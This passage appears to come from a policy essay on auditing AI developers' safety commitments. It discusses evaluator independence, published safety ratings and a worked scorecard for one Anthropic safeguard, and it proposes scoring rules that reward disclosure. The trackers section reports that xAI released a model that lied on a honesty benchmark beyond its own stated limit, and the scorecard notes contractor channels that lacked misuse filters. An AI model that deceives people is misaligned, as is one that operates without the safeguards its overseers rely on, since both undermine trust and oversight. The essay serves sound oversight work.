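Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers'.

| | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | Difference |
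|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | About 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | About 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If no auditor reported a clean plant as dirty, about a third of the "within the limit" readings were false under the old system and about one in twelve under the new one.

The old reports also looked suspicious. For one air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without standing out.

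Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest people.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

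Because the researchers introduced all four parts together, the experiment can't show what central payment would do alone. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. For example, an auditor paid from a central fund could still take a bribe if nobody checked his readings. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about payment than the link Rice and Weber found with consulting fees, because the researchers chose at random which plants paid their own auditors.

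### Silicon Valley Bank's clean opinion

Even an honest audit can mislead people who don't know what it covered. On 24 February 2023, KPMG gave its opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for 2022. Two weeks later the bank collapsed, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning.

*This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes KPMG's opinion that the accounts were fair in all material respects and that the bank had "effective internal control over financial reporting". Controls over financial reporting exist to keep the accounts right, and they don't have to stop a bank from taking foolish risks.

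Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its money into bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Under accounting rules, a bank that intends and is able to hold a bond until it matures can still report it at roughly the price it paid. A bond bought for $100 could therefore stay in the accounts at about $100 when it would sell for only $75. Across the whole bank, the gap was about $15 billion. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

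KPMG's lead partner on the audit told Senate investigators that judging a "risky or even reckless business strategy" was not the firm's job. KPMG also told Fox Business that its opinions rest on evidence available up to the date it signs them (*Auditors didn't flag risks building up in banks*).

This is only a partial defence, because auditors must consider whether a company is likely to stay in business. The Senate staff say that KPMG overlooked at least six warning signs it knew about when it made that assessment. The bank's board had also been considering other auditors, and KPMG's chief operating officer made an unplanned appearance at one of the board's closed meetings. This is the kind of pressure that worries critics of client-paid audits. But the Senate staff take no position on whether KPMG broke auditing standards.

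Bank supervisors had made a broader assessment. For 2021, the Federal Reserve (2023) rated the bank's governance and controls "Deficient-1", based partly on whether its business goals matched the risks it could manage. However, it rated the bank's capital as broadly meeting expectations. The public did not see the letter with these ratings until April 2023, after the bank had collapsed.

Someone examining an AI developer could mislead readers in the same way by reporting that the developer's "safety controls are effective" after testing only whether staff followed the framework.

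### Should AI developers choose their examiners?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports a market in AI auditing. Under his proposal, the government would set safety standards based on outcomes and license private "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would gain some protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 provides for organizations with the same name.

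In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that such a market would reward speed and low prices at the expense of safety. He compares it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate bundles of loans, and could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. The agencies had government approval, but a strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

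Supporters of the market can answer that the rating agencies faced no outcome standard like the one Freedman proposes. An AI verifier whose clients failed to meet the standard could lose its licence and therefore all its business. Freedman also argues that independent verifiers would help separate technical facts from political decisions. On this view, competition would push verifiers to find better ways of measuring safety, whereas a single government inspector might have little reason to do so.

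The threat of losing a licence would work well against frequent harms but much less well against rare catastrophes, because a careless verifier could collect fees for years before a client had a disaster. The accusations against Delve, which it denies, also suggest how attractive a quick, undemanding report can be.

Scholl considers assigning auditors at random but objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around this, because its auditors couldn't compete for clients but could earn more in the second year by being accurate. A public body could do the same for AI by assigning examiners at random and having a second team repeat one in five of their tests. If an examiner had wrongly passed ten controls, the second team would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one of the errors, without waiting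 for a disaster to expose them. Like reperformance, these backchecks would improve grades for adherence more than grades for effectiveness.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate between companies. But a developer could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a harsh report, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

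### Few examiners and little time

For comparison, KPMG billed nearly $20 million for its 2022 audits of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks that failed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit of an AI developer would cost $1 million or more, so a $10 million contribution from one developer might pay for several. Finding enough qualified people to do the audits could be harder than funding them.

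Freedman told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the evaluation sector consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They often have to work quickly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, said outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

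Evaluators are in a weak position to refuse such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses loses its access to unreleased models, and the developer can release the model anyway. A company that needs an audit opinion to file its accounts can't ignore its auditor so easily.

Evaluators can have ties to developers besides payment. METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this benefit and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use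 of Anthropic's products.

A rule against all such connections would leave very few examiners. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. It would be more practical to ban the financial ties that examiners can avoid, such as selling other services to the same developer, and require them to disclose the rest. A law could also guarantee 20 business days for testing before a release, which would help even without more examiners.

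## What published ratings measure, and a worked alternative

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, and the Future of Life Institute, which updates its index twice a year, publish detailed ratings of AI developers' safety work. Neither rating tests whether a developer followed its framework, and both combine answers to different questions into one overall score.

### SaferAI's rating of documents

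SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

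The first three dimensions mostly concern design. For example, raters looked for a statement of the most risk the company would accept, and for safeguards tied to measurable thresholds. But they checked only whether a framework included these elements, without judging whether the elements would work. The study acknowledges that a company could score well even if its threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

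No criterion measures operating effectiveness. Risk governance comes closest, because it covers who makes decisions, whether internal auditors take part and what the board oversees. These arrangements give reason to expect that a developer will follow its framework, but they do not show that it has. On the rating scale, a score of 75% means that implementation "appears thorough", but the raters read only the frameworks, so a developer could earn credit for an audit team that it never set up.

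The four dimensions count equally, so the overall score mixes the quality of the rules with how likely the company is to follow them. Anthropic comes first only because of governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. Without that dimension, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic about 29%.

The scores also age quickly. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

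### The Future of Life Institute's rating of companies

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in its Summer 2026 index. It used evidence up to 3 June from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domains. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

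| Domain | What it mostly concerns | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests the company has run | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Outcomes, such as benchmark results and incidents | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | Design, as written | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | Strategy, research and internal monitoring | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | Conditions for adherence, such as protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
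| Information sharing | Openness | B+ | B- | B- |

Only the safety frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's indicators, is mainly about design. The risk assessment domain looks more like operation, because the institute asks what a company has done instead of what it has promised, but a company can run impressive tests that its framework never required and skip one that it required. The information sharing domain includes an indicator for answering the institute's own survey.

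Raising or lowering the grade in any domain by a full letter changes the overall score by a sixth of a point, so a company could make up for a weaker framework by publishing more about its models. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so an auditor would class much of this evidence as inquiry.

Missing evidence was also a problem. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but each got a D- for safety frameworks, just below the D for xAI, which has one.

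### Trackers of broken promises

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. This is closer to a test of operating effectiveness.

One of its cases is xAI's framework of August 2025, which said the company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. In SaferAI's study, xAI and Anthropic both scored 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers thresholds. Someone who saw only that score would not have known that xAI's threshold had failed to stop the first model to test it.

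Another case is about what counts as a new model. Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Midas Project, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model, then said it had run additional ones. An examiner could settle much of this by comparing the dates of those evaluations with the release date.

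A list of violations can't show how often companies keep their promises, because it leaves out the promises they kept. For example, Anthropic promised to write a sabotage risk report for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A campaign group may also read ambiguous promises more strictly than a neutral examiner would.

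The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a study of whether companies kept their earlier voluntary commitments. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, such as with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone can look for a watermark, but companies seldom disclose how they protect their weights, so the low score may partly reflect missing information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments of compliance remain limited because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist.

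### Grading one commitment

A grader could instead start from a single promise. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections are safeguards against misuse of the models and theft of their weights. They include filters at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers.

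The objective comes from the policy, which says that at this level of capability, developers should be able to argue that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a developer's products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic has promised the controls and expects to meet this standard continuously, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

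Homewood and colleagues describe a method in which the company, or a firm it hires, first writes down the concrete outcomes that a commitment requires. It then identifies the controls already in place for each outcome and designs any that are missing. The reviewer tests a random selection and reports deviations and doubts. Their example gives each control a single yes-or-no box, but a grader who wants to judge design and operation separately needs two boxes.

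The table lists six controls for Anthropic's promise. The policy mentions the filters, the exemptions for trusted users, the attack tests and the updates in Risk Reports. The other two, fourth and fifth in the table, come from plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and described as non-binding, so a grader would have to check whether the company adopted them.

| Control | When it should operate | What is known about its operation |
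|---|---|---|
| Every channel has a filter at least as robust as the first version | Every exchange | Deviation: contractors' exchanges had no bioweapon filters for eleven months |
| Staff vet trusted users before exempting them from the filters | Every exemption | Not determinable |
| Red teams and outside bug hunters attack the filters | Continually, and after each change | Not determinable |
| Staff fix each new way around the filters | Every discovery | Not determinable |
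| A colleague approves each request for access to the weights | Every request | Not determinable |
| Anthropic reports on its protections in its Risk Reports | Every report | Operated at least once, in August 2026 |

An examiner judging the design would find that the plan has several layers and that attack tests can reveal when one of them weakens. The promise about robustness is also fairly easy to check, because the examiner could run the same attacks against the first filter and the current one.

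But a filter as robust as the first one may not be good enough for a more capable model. Suppose the filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and each attempt that gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a weapon. If a newer model raises that chance to 1 in 100, the same filter leaves ten times the risk. To keep the risk the same, the filter would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. "Maintain" also sets a low standard if the original protections had gaps. If the contractors' channel had no filter, Anthropic could maintain its protections and still leave that channel open.

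The promise of "a number of noteworthy security controls" is too vague to test. Anthropic is more specific about models that could automate AI research. For those, it plans to make its red team better than its bug bounty participants at finding ways around safeguards. A similar standard for the security controls would give an examiner something to measure.

To fill the blanks and record any deviations, an examiner would need the filter settings for every channel, a dated list of exemptions, reports of attack tests, repair records, and access logs for the weights. The Risk Reports might supply some of this, but the company writes them itself.

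The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, but Anthropic can hardly have granted the contractors one, because it had not noticed the gap. Anthropic could argue that the objective covers only "product surfaces" and that contractors' work is not a product. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August, so more than nine of the eleven months must have come before version 3.4 took effect, and a grader who looked only at that version could miss most of the failure. Earlier versions also required ASL-3 safeguards once a model reached certain thresholds, so the card should include the gap and give its dates.

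The grader should enter "high" for exposure to override until Anthropic shows who could refuse a request to weaken a filter. The part of the policy that contains this commitment doesn't specify whose agreement staff need. Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules on use, but only for developers whose models can automate research. Since version 3.2, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. That makes it harder to pick a friendly reviewer, but doesn't prevent an executive from switching off a filter.

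**State the assurance.** The record of operation comes from Anthropic, and METR's reviews of its Risk Reports do not give a conclusion on whether it kept this promise. The finished card might look like this:

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Design | Partly sound. The required robustness does not rise with the model's capabilities, and the security controls are unspecified |
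| Operation | Not determinable overall. Of six controls, one operated at least once, one had a deviation and four are unknown |
| Known deviation | No bioweapon filters on contractors' exchanges for eleven months, mostly before version 3.4 |
| Exposure to override | High until Anthropic shows who must agree to weaken a filter |
| Assurance | None from an independent examiner |

### What a letter would hide

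To turn the operation entry into a letter grade, a grader would have to decide how to count the four blanks. If she counted them as failures, Anthropic would pass one control in six, or 17%. If she ignored them, it would pass one in two, or 50%, and if she counted them as passes, five in six, or 83%. In an American school, the same evidence would earn an F by either of the first two methods and a B by the third.

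Each reader can also use the card to decide what to do next. Anthropic could confirm that the filters are on in every channel and publish a comparison with the first version. An outside examiner would know which records to request. A customer could see that nobody independent has checked the controls, which a grade of B would not show.

Cards are harder to compare than letter grades, and journalists and investors will want a ranking. A grader can still rank companies on a single entry, such as the share of critical controls that an independent examiner has tested, as long as she doesn't present it as a ranking of safety.

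### More work and many blanks

Cards take a great deal of work. SaferAI's researchers scored 780 combinations of company and criterion and wrote more than 100,000 words to explain the scores. If twelve frameworks each contained 20 commitments, with six controls per commitment, a grader would have to examine 1,440 controls. Separate findings for design and operation would bring the total to 2,880 entries, nearly four times the number in SaferAI's study, and the findings on operation would need evidence from inside the companies.

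Homewood and colleagues also warn that a control list may need changes before each new review, and that a rigid one could slow a company's response to new risks. Anthropic's policy changes so often that a list could be out of date within months. A sensible first list would cover the five or so commitments whose failure could do the most harm, though it would leave out many smaller promises, some of which may turn out to matter.

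Most entries for operation would be blank at first, which would accurately show how little outsiders know, though it may look like a failure of the method. The greater danger is that developers come to prefer leaving entries blank, because a blank looks better than a deviation.

### The penalty for honesty

The Future of Life Institute's index shows how a company can draw criticism by disclosing its practices. The institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. OpenAI said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The index then advised OpenAI, but no other company, to assess risks before broad internal use. The recommendation is reasonable, and OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, but a rival with the same practice could have avoided the criticism by not disclosing it.

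Suppose a rater starts each control at 100 points and deducts 30 for a deviation that the company discloses or 50 for one that outsiders uncover. A company that discloses a deviation scores 70. If outsiders would find the deviation with probability *p*, a company that hides it has an expected score of 100 − 50*p*. The company that hides it has the higher expected score whenever *p* is below 60%, and outsiders seldom have that good a chance of finding a deviation inside a company.

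The fault lies in giving 100 points to a company when nobody knows whether it did anything. A better rule would give a blank fewer points than any full disclosure:

| What the grader knows about a control | Points for operation |
|---|---|
| An independent examiner tested it and found no material deviation | 80 to 100 |
| The developer disclosed how often it should have operated and every known deviation, before anyone else found one | 50 to 75, fewer for worse deviations |
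| Not determinable | 40 |
| Someone else found a deviation that the developer had not disclosed | 0 to 30, fewest if the developer knew |

A company that hides a lapse now gets at most 40 points, while one that discloses it fully gets at least 50. Disclosure scores higher however likely detection is, so the rater doesn't have to estimate that likelihood. If an examiner invited by the company finds a lapse the company didn't know about, the lapse should count as disclosed. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to keep examiners out.

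The requirement to disclose how often the control should have operated prevents a company from earning up to 75 points by admitting one trivial lapse. Anthropic's 2024 account of its four shortfalls would not have qualified, because it omitted the number of requirements the company had checked. An incomplete disclosure like that would leave the score unchanged at 40.

A company that discloses a serious failure would score above one that keeps excellent records private. Critics could object to this, but the private company can fix it by releasing its records or letting an examiner see them. A company earns points for evidence, not safety, so the points should never cancel a material weakness. A grader should still list the weakness on the card, and anyone who relies on the card should treat a blank on a critical control as cautiously as a disclosed weakness. Otherwise the company that disclosed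 its weakness would lose customers to one that might have the same weakness and hasn't looked for it.

A rater's rule can't remove the penalties that others impose. California can still fine developers that break their own frameworks, and plaintiffs' lawyers may use any disclosure in a lawsuit. A regulator could help by reducing the fine for lapses that a company promptly reports and repairs, while keeping the full fine for lapses it hides.
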